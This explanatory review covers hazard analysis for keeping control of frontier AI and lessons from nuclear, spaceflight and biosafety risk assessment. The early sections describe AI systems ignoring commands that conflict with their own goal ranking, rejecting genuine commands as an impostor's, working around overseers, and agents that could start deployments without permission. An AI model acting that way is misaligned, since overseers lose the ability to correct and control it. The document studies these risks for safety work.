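Hollnagel's method is meant for work that analysts can observe, but this team had only descriptions of how the work should go, so the patterns are hypotheses about real companies. The one about new models has some support. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety non-profit, OpenAI said in a survey that external safety testers had finished their work *after* broad internal deployment. This shows that a model can enter wide internal use before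 outside testing is complete, but not that OpenAI's monitoring was badly tuned.

Carlucci and colleagues also discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. They had to adapt FRAM, which treats technology as steadier than people, because an AI agent's output varies a great deal. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works around its overseers.

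### Sorting the causes

Six months earlier, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, had produced a checklist for analysts who reach the last step of STPA and need ideas about causes. (Sean Fillingham worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.) They took one simple control loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and went through its parts in turn:

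| Part of the loop | Example of how people could lose control |
|---|---|
| How the controllers choose an action | They know they should switch the AI off, but their organisation depends on it |
| What the controllers believe about the system | They think the AI is less capable than it is, or more capable |
| The system containing the AI | The AI ranks its goals differently from its designers and ignores commands that conflict with its ranking |
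| The path for commands | The AI rejects a genuine command as coming from an impostor |

Sorting causes this way helps because different causes need different remedies. If managers can already see a problem with the system but can't switch it off because the organisation depends on it, they need a fallback that lets work continue without it, rather than better monitoring.

Barrett and colleagues also describe controls that weaken gradually. After a period without accidents, a company or government may mistake its luck for evidence that a safeguard was unnecessary. Following Leveson, they recommend regular audits and a formal review whenever the system changes, since these can reveal weaknesses before an accident does. Both measures would also address the drift in Carlucci and colleagues' study.

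Barrett and colleagues tried the checklist on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found it easy to apply, and many of its entries fitted the case. But they had written the checklist, chosen the case and done the analysis themselves, and no second team worked without the checklist for comparison. The study covers only systems already in operation, and leaves out higher management, regulators and groups of interacting agents. They consider it an open question whether the approach would work for AGI. They suggest that if nobody could design an adequate control structure for a planned AI, the attempt would at least show its designers that they shouldn't build it.

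### Gaps on paper

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an action with no publicly named owner may have one inside the company. The gap still matters when the action is a legal duty, because outsiders should be able to check who is responsible for it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who looked at named companies, similarly found that safety frameworks sometimes lacked clear decision authority. They also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Both groups relied heavily on public documents, so their agreement is mainly evidence about what companies publish.

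The analysis is also uncertain because Carlucci and colleagues wrote the concept of operations themselves. They wrote that the lab "holds some capability to pause, restrict, or reroute model use", without naming who in the lab would do it. If one of their sources did name someone, their summary created the gap. They published the text and their list of sources, so a critic can check this. Because the text is a composite, it may also describe a combination of safeguards that no single company has.

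The method included a step to distinguish gaps in the official documents from gaps in practice. After deriving requirements from the official sources, the analysts were to compare them with operational research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. The published study doesn't report how many requirements fell into each category, which would have been one of its most useful results.

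A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, roughly 11 for each unsafe action, and a separate instance sorted them into broader types (about 30 according to the paper's text, 35 in its table). The researchers checked the scenarios, but they describe the types as candidates and warn that a model's help can skew which possibilities people consider. A language model asked how language models might cause harm could also share their blind spots. This resembles a hazard on the researchers' own list, in which the system being evaluated comes to influence the safety criteria.

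*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that reduces one part of this risk. Ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the language model only fills them in. The model therefore can't skip a combination, but it can still fill in a slot incorrectly.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they had no data on how often the contributing events happen or how much harm would follow. A developer therefore can't tell from the study whether slow shutdowns are a bigger danger than gradual drift, but could still start with the easy changes, such as naming the person who can withdraw a model.

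### Access and adoption

An internal document assigning each duty to a person or team could resolve many of the STECA findings quickly. Drift is harder to check because it has to be measured over time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest recording how long it takes to intervene after an alert, how many exceptions to the rules are in force and how old they are, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how good the reviews are, judged from a sample. A developer could also use these figures, together with records of past incidents, to start ranking its hazards. Some of the figures could help an attacker, so the researchers propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

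Outsiders have had this kind of access at least once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. This let METR judge the risk at real companies, and it concluded that their agents could plausibly have started small deployments without permission but couldn't have made them highly robust. The companies could redact information about themselves or withdraw without public notice, so the arrangement still gave METR less than an auditor would want. METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity rather than by a control structure, but a hazard analyst would need much the same access.

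Google already uses STPA for a different purpose. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), two of the company's engineers, describe adopting Leveson's approach to prevent failures in its online services. One example is a program that reduced a service's computing allowance whenever the service seemed to be using too little of it. In 2021, the program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could catch such a mistake, but nobody was notified of the pending cut, and it caused a major outage. The engineers report that STPA has since uncovered hundreds of scenarios in other systems, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks. In March 2026, two Google employees helped teach the method at an MIT workshop, using software outages as the example (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026,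 *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*).

There is no clear public evidence that any developer has adopted STPA, STECA or FRAM to keep control of a frontier model, which is a different task from preventing outages. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks described unstructured ways of identifying hazards. Google's experience suggests that an analysis needn't require prohibitive resources, though Rismani and colleagues warn that a company also has to value safety enough to give people time to do it.

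## Designing for the worst credible accident

STPA and similar methods rely on analysts to work out how people could lose control of a system. American reactor engineers in the 1950s had too little operating experience to list the ways a large reactor might go wrong, so they tried to rely less on such a list. They chose one very bad accident, calculated how much harm it could do, and built barriers meant to hold no matter what caused the accident.

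### Putting a limit on an accident

Engineers can design for the worst credible accident because a reactor contains a limited amount of everything dangerous. The quantity of radioactive material in the fuel depends on how long the reactor has run and at what power. The cooling water holds a known amount of heat. If the largest pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam, and an engineer can calculate the highest pressure the steam could reach in a building of a given size. That pressure is the same whether the pipe broke because of a bad weld or an earthquake. The engineer then specifies a building that can withstand somewhat more than that pressure.

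The method works only if some physical or biological law limits the harm, so that engineers can know the limit without predicting behaviour. Developers of advanced AI would need a comparable limit, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

Regulators called the chosen event the *maximum credible accident*. They later replaced it with a set of *design-basis accidents*, which a plant's safety systems must be shown to withstand. *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that nobody expects these accidents to happen during a plant's life. Such an accident may damage some fuel, but its consequences outside the site must stay within set limits. In a *severe accident*, several systems fail and the core is badly damaged or melts. American regulators mostly tried to make severe accidents less likely, and wrote few rules for coping with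 them.

### Distance, then concrete

Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense". According to the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, these included shielding walls, backup cooling and a "last ditch" shutdown device that would have wrecked the reactor to save its operators. Hanford's remoteness also offered protection, but power companies wanted to build closer to their customers, so commercial plants had to rely more on equipment and on a containment building, the large, often domed structure around the reactor.

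The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued a siting rule in 1962 that required applicants to assume a "substantial meltdown" of the core. The accompanying calculation assumed that all the noble gases, 50% of the iodine and 1% of the solids entered the containment at once, regardless of how the core had melted. At a hypothetical leak rate of 0.1% of the containment's air per day, about 0.05% of the reactor's iodine would escape on the first day, from which the applicant could calculate the dose at the site boundary. Engineers came to use the same assumed release to specify sprays, leak limits and protection for the control room.

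The rule assumed that the containment would hold. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) had already considered what might happen if it didn't. The study's hypothetical reactor produced 500 megawatts of heat and, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, stood 30 miles upwind of a major city.

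| Worst-case estimate in WASH-740 | Upper figure |
|---|---:|
| Deaths | 3,400 |
| Injuries | 43,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion |
| Land contaminated | 150,000 square miles |

The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* describes this as a maximum credible accident, but the worst case went further by assuming that the containment had also failed. The same page reports that a 1965 update raised the figures to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The AEC's analysts had chosen pessimistic values for many factors. They could not calculate the probability of such an accident, although experts generally agreed that it was exceedingly low. WASH-740 stressed that destruction of the core would endanger the public only if "two additional lines of defense" also failed (NRC, 2016).

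A consequence study can be useful without estimating an accident's probability. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) write that reactor manufacturers refused to proceed without more insurance than the $60 million per reactor that private companies offered. In August 1957, Congress added $500 million of government cover, a figure that one senator had picked rather arbitrarily. WASH-740's worst case would have cost 12.5 times the combined private and government cover.

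### When containment stopped being certain

The containment argument depended on the size of the reactor. By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity, but they had only operated plants of 200 megawatts or less. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and a larger core produces more. Walker and Wellock note that manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion.

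The AEC's outside advisers pressed it to investigate, and in October 1967 a task force reported that a loss of cooling water could lead to a breach of containment if the emergency cooling system also failed. Regulators had treated the containment building as an independent last barrier. They now had to assume that it might hold only if the emergency cooling worked, so preventing a meltdown became much more important.

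There was little evidence that emergency cooling would work. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested it on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had drained the model. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests didn't show that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. But the result surprised the researchers and raised doubts about how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) predicted the effects of a reactor losing its cooling water. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, then issued interim limits that forced some plants to run at lower peak temperatures.

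According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer thought it was arbitrary to choose a few accidents, and in 1967 he proposed that analysts examine a whole range of them along with their probabilities. The AEC later commissioned such an analysis, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

### A small leak at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when pressure rose, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it. The *Report of the President's Commission* on the accident records that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument seemed to show plenty of water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half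 the fuel melted.

The designers of the Three Mile Island plant had analysed the sudden break of a huge pipe, which loses water far faster than a valve stuck open. They assumed that a plant able to survive the large break would also survive a small one. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island traced this mistake to the natural tendency of regulators and industry to ask what the worst equipment failure could be. A large break develops so quickly that machines must respond automatically, while a small one leaves time for people to get involved, and they may misunderstand what is happening. The designers had ranked accidents by the size of the break, which is a poor guide to how hard an accident is to manage.

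An inquiry by the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, concluded that reviewing a few stylised accidents was no longer enough. Some important accidents fell outside the set, and the reviews made little allowance for human factors. Leveson would say the operators had a wrong process model, and the indicator light is a good example of the missing feedback her methods are designed to find.

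But the containment building largely worked. It held when hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside it, and the authorities did not need to order a general evacuation. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the way designers had chosen which accidents to design for, and weaker evidence for building a strong barrier that doesn't depend on that choice. Afterwards the NRC required hydrogen controls, including inert gas in some containments and igniters in others to burn off the hydrogen before it could build up.

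### The wave at Fukushima

The earthquake that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. Its three running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, as planned. The first large tsunami wave arrived about 46 minutes after the earthquake. The plant's defences allowed for waves of at most 5.7 metres, but the actual waves were over 14 metres high, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011). The flood left the site with one working diesel generator, which could supply only Units 5 and 6. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted and their containments failed.

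The shaking had also exceeded the designers' assumptions, yet the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* found no sign that it had affected the main safety features. Japanese engineers had built in large margins against earthquakes but not against floods. A structure designed for a certain amount of shaking will often survive somewhat more, whereas water that rises just above a doorsill can disable every electrical cabinet in the room. Engineers call this abrupt failure a *cliff-edge effect*. A designer who has chosen a worst case should therefore also check what happens slightly beyond it.

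People disagree about whether anyone should have expected such a wave. The original designers relied mainly on historical records, and Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes of that size had occurred in similar geological settings elsewhere. But the plant's owner, TEPCO, had made trial calculations with a newer government model that came close to the real flood. Nuclear Engineering International reports that one 2008 estimate was as high as 15.7 metres. TEPCO was still evaluating the matter in 2011 and had built no extra defences in response.

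In 2022, a Tokyo court found the government model reliable enough to oblige TEPCO's managers to act, and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. In June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, finding that the tsunami had not been foreseeable (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*). Both courts had considered the same forecast. The word "credible" leaves room for this kind of disagreement, and before an accident the people judging what is credible may also have to pay for a higher seawall.

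### Barriers that fail together

*Defence in depth* means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Fukushima had equipment for reliable normal operation, equipment to return the plant to a safe state after a disturbance, and safety systems for accidents. The flood hit all three layers at once and left the operators without most of the instruments and controls they needed to limit the damage.

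A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real plant. Suppose a system has three barriers, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood. The chance of losing them all is then at least

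0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or about once in 2,000. Each barrier is exactly as reliable as before, but the system is 500 times more likely to fail. The obvious improvements help less than one might expect:

| Illustrative design | Independent failures | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three barriers, each failing once in 100 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Four barriers, each failing once in 100 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 2,000 |
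| Three barriers, each failing once in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 20,000 |

A fourth barrier adds almost nothing if the flood reaches it too. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 0.5% would do as much good as making every barrier ten times more reliable, and may be cheaper. Engineers can do this by putting one generator on a hill, cooling it by a different method, or giving two teams different instruments. Similarly, pressure to work faster might weaken all the safeguards of the AI developer in Carlucci and colleagues' study at once.

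The shared portion is also the hardest figure to measure in advance. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times to learn how often it fails to start, but those tests won't include a 14-metre wave. The final answer depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, which is a guess for a system that nobody has built.

### Two calculations about fusion

People can get a physical limit wrong too. American weapons physicists made two predictions about nuclear fusion in the 1940s and 1950s, and only one was correct.

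During the Second World War, some physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The best-known analysis, Los Alamos report LA-602 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic test. The historian Alex Wellerstein says on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which he has not seen, and that the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

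For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain energy faster than it loses it. Fusion supplies the energy. The main loss occurs when electrons in the hot gas give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure.

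Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at one temperature, an uncomfortably small margin when the whole atmosphere is at stake. But heating enough air to that temperature would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and at that scale another effect would also carry energy away from the reaction.

The physicists did not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning" and called more work highly desirable. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. To ignite, the oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

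The other prediction was the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and had treated the lithium-7, more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well. This produced more tritium, more fusion and more neutrons, which split more of the bomb's uranium. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone.

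Bravo's designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for a limit. A best estimate can be badly wrong if it omits one reaction. The Bravo team could instead have calculated the energy released if every nucleus of fuel in the device reacted, much as reactor engineers start from everything in the core. That figure would have been well above 15 megatons whether or not they understood lithium-7. Planning for it would also have meant clearing a much larger area of ocean, probably unnecessarily in most tests, which is the usual drawback of using a true upper limit.

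LA-602 could also have missed an important reaction. It checked several besides nitrogen with nitrogen, including reactions with hydrogen from steam over the sea. An overlooked reaction was less likely to overturn its conclusion because the report had heavily exaggerated the energy gains and because the radiation losses would occur whichever reaction supplied the heat.

### Quarantine for the Moon

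The Apollo programme's planners had to consider whether astronauts might bring back a living organism from the Moon. Most scientists thought life there very unlikely, but nobody could calculate the harm an unknown microbe might do, and health and agriculture officials insisted on precautions. NASA therefore tried to build a barrier that would contain any organism. It planned to isolate the astronauts for three weeks after their contact with the Moon, and to keep the rocks in sealed cabinets at a special laboratory in Houston while staff exposed animals and plants to lunar material.

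The Apollo 11 quarantine barrier leaked from the beginning. When the capsule landed in the Pacific in July 1969 with lunar dust inside, a Navy swimmer opened the hatch and passed protective suits to the crew. Planners had considered lifting the closed capsule onto the ship with the men still in it, but rejected this largely for the crew's safety and comfort. In Houston, equipment cracked and gloves tore, and workers exposed to lunar material had to join the quarantine.

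NASA found no lunar life and dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14. The breaches did no harm because there was nothing to contain, so the outcome doesn't show that the precautions were adequate. The three-week quarantine period was also a guess based on diseases on Earth, and would have missed an organism that took longer to cause symptoms. The planners had a barrier that was supposed to contain any organism, but it had to be opened to let the astronauts out, and the astronauts' immediate safety took priority over a remote danger to everyone else.

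### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have since reached a different answer about an organism they might create themselves, the *mirror bacterium*. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms use left-handed amino acids to make proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has built one, but some researchers wanted to, partly because it could make mirror molecules to use as medicines.

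In December 2024, an international group of scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages and warned that a mirror organism could threaten humanity's existence (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Immune systems rely on molecules that recognise or cut up parts of an invading microbe, and many of those molecules would fit a mirror microbe badly. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not reproduce in it. It could still feed on nutrients that have no handedness, so it might spread through soil, water, plants and animals with few natural enemies.

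A reactor engineer can use physical laws to calculate the highest pressure a building will have to withstand. The mirror-life researchers used known biology to argue that many of the body's existing barriers wouldn't work, but they found no reliable upper limit on the spread.

The scientists also doubted that artificial containment would work. A mirror bacterium could escape in a laboratory accident or be stolen. It could be designed to need a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but someone could later remove that dependence, perhaps on purpose. If the bacterium got loose, releasing mirror viruses to attack it might reduce its numbers, but Hanks, in The Debrief, quotes the technical report's judgement that this would have "little realistic prospect" of averting large and irreversible harm. The scientists therefore advised against creating mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed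 them to be safe. In the 1970s, by contrast, biologists had let recombinant DNA experiments resume under containment rules.

Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had an interest in continuing the research. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers describe starting work on a mirror cell around 2018. Scientists who helped write the warning said in Think Global Health that the possible benefits no longer seemed to justify the danger. Their interest in the work makes it harder to dismiss them as outsiders hostile to the field, though it doesn't show that their biology is correct.

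The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) published a substantial objection from an immunologist, Dr Perrin, who thought the discussion had paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond, what makes a microbe cause disease, and the many drugs that might work against it. A bacterium that is hard to digest may still be poor at infecting people. Researchers can safely test parts of this, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, but these tests would not show how a whole organism would behave. Even a strong immune response in people would remove only part of the concern, because the bacterium might also harm forests, where drugs would be less useful than in a hospital.

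In 2026, the debate has shifted partly to where research should stop. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, issued in February 2026, distinguishes self-replicating mirror organisms from individual mirror molecules, which are not the main concern but may carry some risk. It reports that some scientists would draw a red line at the mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins. In July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still described mirror life as hypothetical.

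A ban on making mirror ribosomes would keep permitted research further from a living mirror cell. It could also deny drug developers a convenient way to make long mirror proteins, which the body breaks down slowly. If the ban covers only complete mirror bacteria, chemists can keep those benefits, but they may also finish most of the difficult work for someone willing to violate it.

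## Estimating accident probabilities without accidents

Scientists could advise against making mirror bacteria without estimating how likely a disaster was, because the possible harm had no clear limit and nobody yet depended on the organism. Regulators of power stations and airliners can rarely avoid such estimates, because they must decide whether a plant is safe enough to run or which improvements to require first. Both decisions depend partly on how often accidents happen, but with a new technology, the accidents that matter most may never have happened.

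Analysts usually estimate the probability of an accident that has not yet happened with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They break the accident into smaller events that are common enough to count, such as a pump failing to start, and calculate how often those events would occur together. In nuclear power and spaceflight, where estimates can be checked against later accidents, careful estimates have tended to be several times too low.

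### A small example

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where a safeguard can work or fail. Suppose a reactor needs electricity to keep its fuel cool after it shuts down. A tree for this reactor could start with the plant losing outside power, which engineers estimate from grid records happens about once in ten years (an invented figure).

| Backup power | Operators restore power in time | Outcome | Times per year |
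|---|---|---|---:|
| Works (0.999) | Not needed | Safe | 0.0999 |
| Fails (0.001) | Yes (0.9) | Safe | 0.00009 |
| Fails (0.001) | No (0.1) | Core damage | 0.00001 |

Nobody has a long record of backup power failing during blackouts, so the analyst calculates the probability of failure with a fault tree. In tests, each of the two generators fails to start one time in 50. If they fail independently, both will fail 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time. They also share a fuel supply, which is unusable 0.0006 of the time. Either problem would leave the plant without power in a blackout, so the total probability of failure is about 0.001.

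The analyst may have no useful data on whether operators can restore power in time, and so asks experts, who put the chance of failure at one in ten. Multiplying along the bottom row gives 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one damaged core in 100,000 years of operation.

If the experts think the operators' chance of failure could be anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2, the estimated accident rate ranges from one in 500,000 years to one in 20,000 years. In a real assessment, most inputs have ranges like this. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of results.

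That spread covers only what the analyst put in the tree, and more careful generator figures would not reveal an event left out of it. Suppose the tree omits a cable fire that happens once in 1,000 years on average, cuts off outside power and both generators, and damages so many instruments that the operators fail half the time. The fire adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 accidents a year, 50 times the original estimate.

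### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission wanted an estimate of the chance of a major reactor accident, and in March 1972 its adviser Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. According to Nuclear News (2021), Rasmussen proposed to add up the probabilities of many chains of component failures, using fault trees, faster computers and the growing body of operating data. His team's *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it as the first full-scope use of the method. Unlike the earlier WASH-740, it gave a probability, putting the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 for each year that an American reactor operated.

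In 1977, the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, choosing members with a wide range of views on nuclear safety. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds on the study's accident estimates were, in general, "greatly understated".

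The reviewers found mistakes in both directions. WASH-1400 did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and it often used pessimistic values because that was the habit in regulation. Both would make the estimate too high. But the study also dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems, and it may have left out important accidents, which would make the estimate too low. The reviewers were unconvinced by its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They also found that some of its statistical methods were wrong.

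Lewis and his colleagues disliked the presentation too. Readers could hardly follow a calculation through the report, which made it difficult to check, and the executive summary, the part most people read, conveyed too little of the uncertainty. Some people had used the study to argue that reactors were acceptably safe, a conclusion it could not support. Still, the group called the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown.

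WASH-1400 correctly concluded that small leaks, operating disturbances and human errors contributed a large part of the risk. In September 1978, the Lewis group complained that neither the Commission's research nor its rules adequately reflected this finding. Six months later, a small leak and errors by misled operators destroyed the core at Three Mile Island.

### Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

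Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared WASH-1400's prediction with the later record. They counted three core-melt accidents at commercial plants worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the predicted one.

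Three accidents are too few to prove the estimate wrong. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would still have been about 4%. The Chernobyl reactor was also a Soviet design that WASH-1400 had not studied. On the other hand, Fukushima counts here as one accident although three cores melted. Counting each core separately gives five meltdowns, or 1 in 3,000 reactor-years. The estimate was probably too low, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

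Benjamin and colleagues think the shortfall came from what WASH-1400 left out. They classify only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already understood, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. Three Mile Island became serious mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had not included, and existing analyses did not cover the kind of mistakes made at Chernobyl. This explanation fits the evidence, but it depends on classifying accidents after they happened, and they acknowledge that some people would not count Fukushima as a risk analysts already understood.

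The study's defenders had been more confident. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) reported an industry conclusion that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much, and held that operating experience showed the core-melt estimate could not be too low. Some of its comparisons included US Navy reactors. Later assessments found more that WASH-1400 had missed. NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of five American plants, listed leaking seals on coolant pumps and hidden dependencies between systems, though analysts had also discovered new ways for a plant to recover.

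### The Shuttle's first flights

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

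NASA had done little to test such figures. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* argues that early estimates of the Moon programme's risk were disturbingly high, and that the agency stopped making them to avoid alarming the public. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that NASA relied on a failure modes and effects analysis, which ranked each failure by its worst consequence. Anything that could kill the crew went into the top category. This showed engineers which parts mattered, but a one-in-ten danger could get the same label as a one-in-a-million danger.

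In 2011, near the end of the programme, NASA's Teri Hamlin used the latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to calculate how dangerous earlier flights had been. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce her figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that gives slightly worse odds.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of disaster per flight |
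|---|---:|
| Managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 |
| Hindsight, first 9 flights, as the newspaper reported | 1 in 9 |
| Hindsight, next 16 flights, as the newspaper reported | 1 in 10 |
| Actual losses over the whole programme, 2 in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

The hindsight figures may be somewhat high. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, which it did before losing a Shuttle on the 25th. Analysts who know what killed two crews may also give those causes too much weight. Even so, the managers' figure was far too low, because it implies a chance of only about 1 in 4,000 of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights.

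*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell during those 25 flights, since nobody had dealt with its main causes. It dropped in steps after the accidents revealed those causes. Risk could also rise. Benjamin and colleagues describe how NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank, for regulatory reasons, after which more debris struck the orbiter and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

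A proper assessment before the Challenger disaster would also have underestimated the risk, but by much less than the managers did. Benjamin and colleagues took the modern model and removed what NASA had learned from its two accidents. For Challenger's last flight, this gave a risk of roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the full model's hindsight estimate. That is still 2,000 times higher than the managers' estimate, and probably high enough to have changed decisions about who should fly.

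Benjamin and colleagues suggest allowing for unknown dangers by multiplying the calculated risk. Past rockets give some idea of the multiplier. Early launches of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, developed in a hurry, failed about ten times as often as known causes would explain. For the American Atlas rocket, the ratio was three. For Delta it was about one, because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed on five of ten launches in its first year. To meet a safety goal of 1 in 1,000, a team rushing a new design might therefore need a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000. These multipliers come from rockets and similar machines, so they offer little guidance for a technology with no comparable predecessors.

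### What failure-free testing can show

Engineers can also avoid the trees altogether by running a system many times and counting failures. The difficulty comes when there are none. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

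(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 successful trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The Shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster could only rule out a risk above about 1 in 8, so they were consistent with the high risk NASA later calculated. Confirming WASH-1400's figure from experience alone would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, four times the total Benjamin and colleagues counted.

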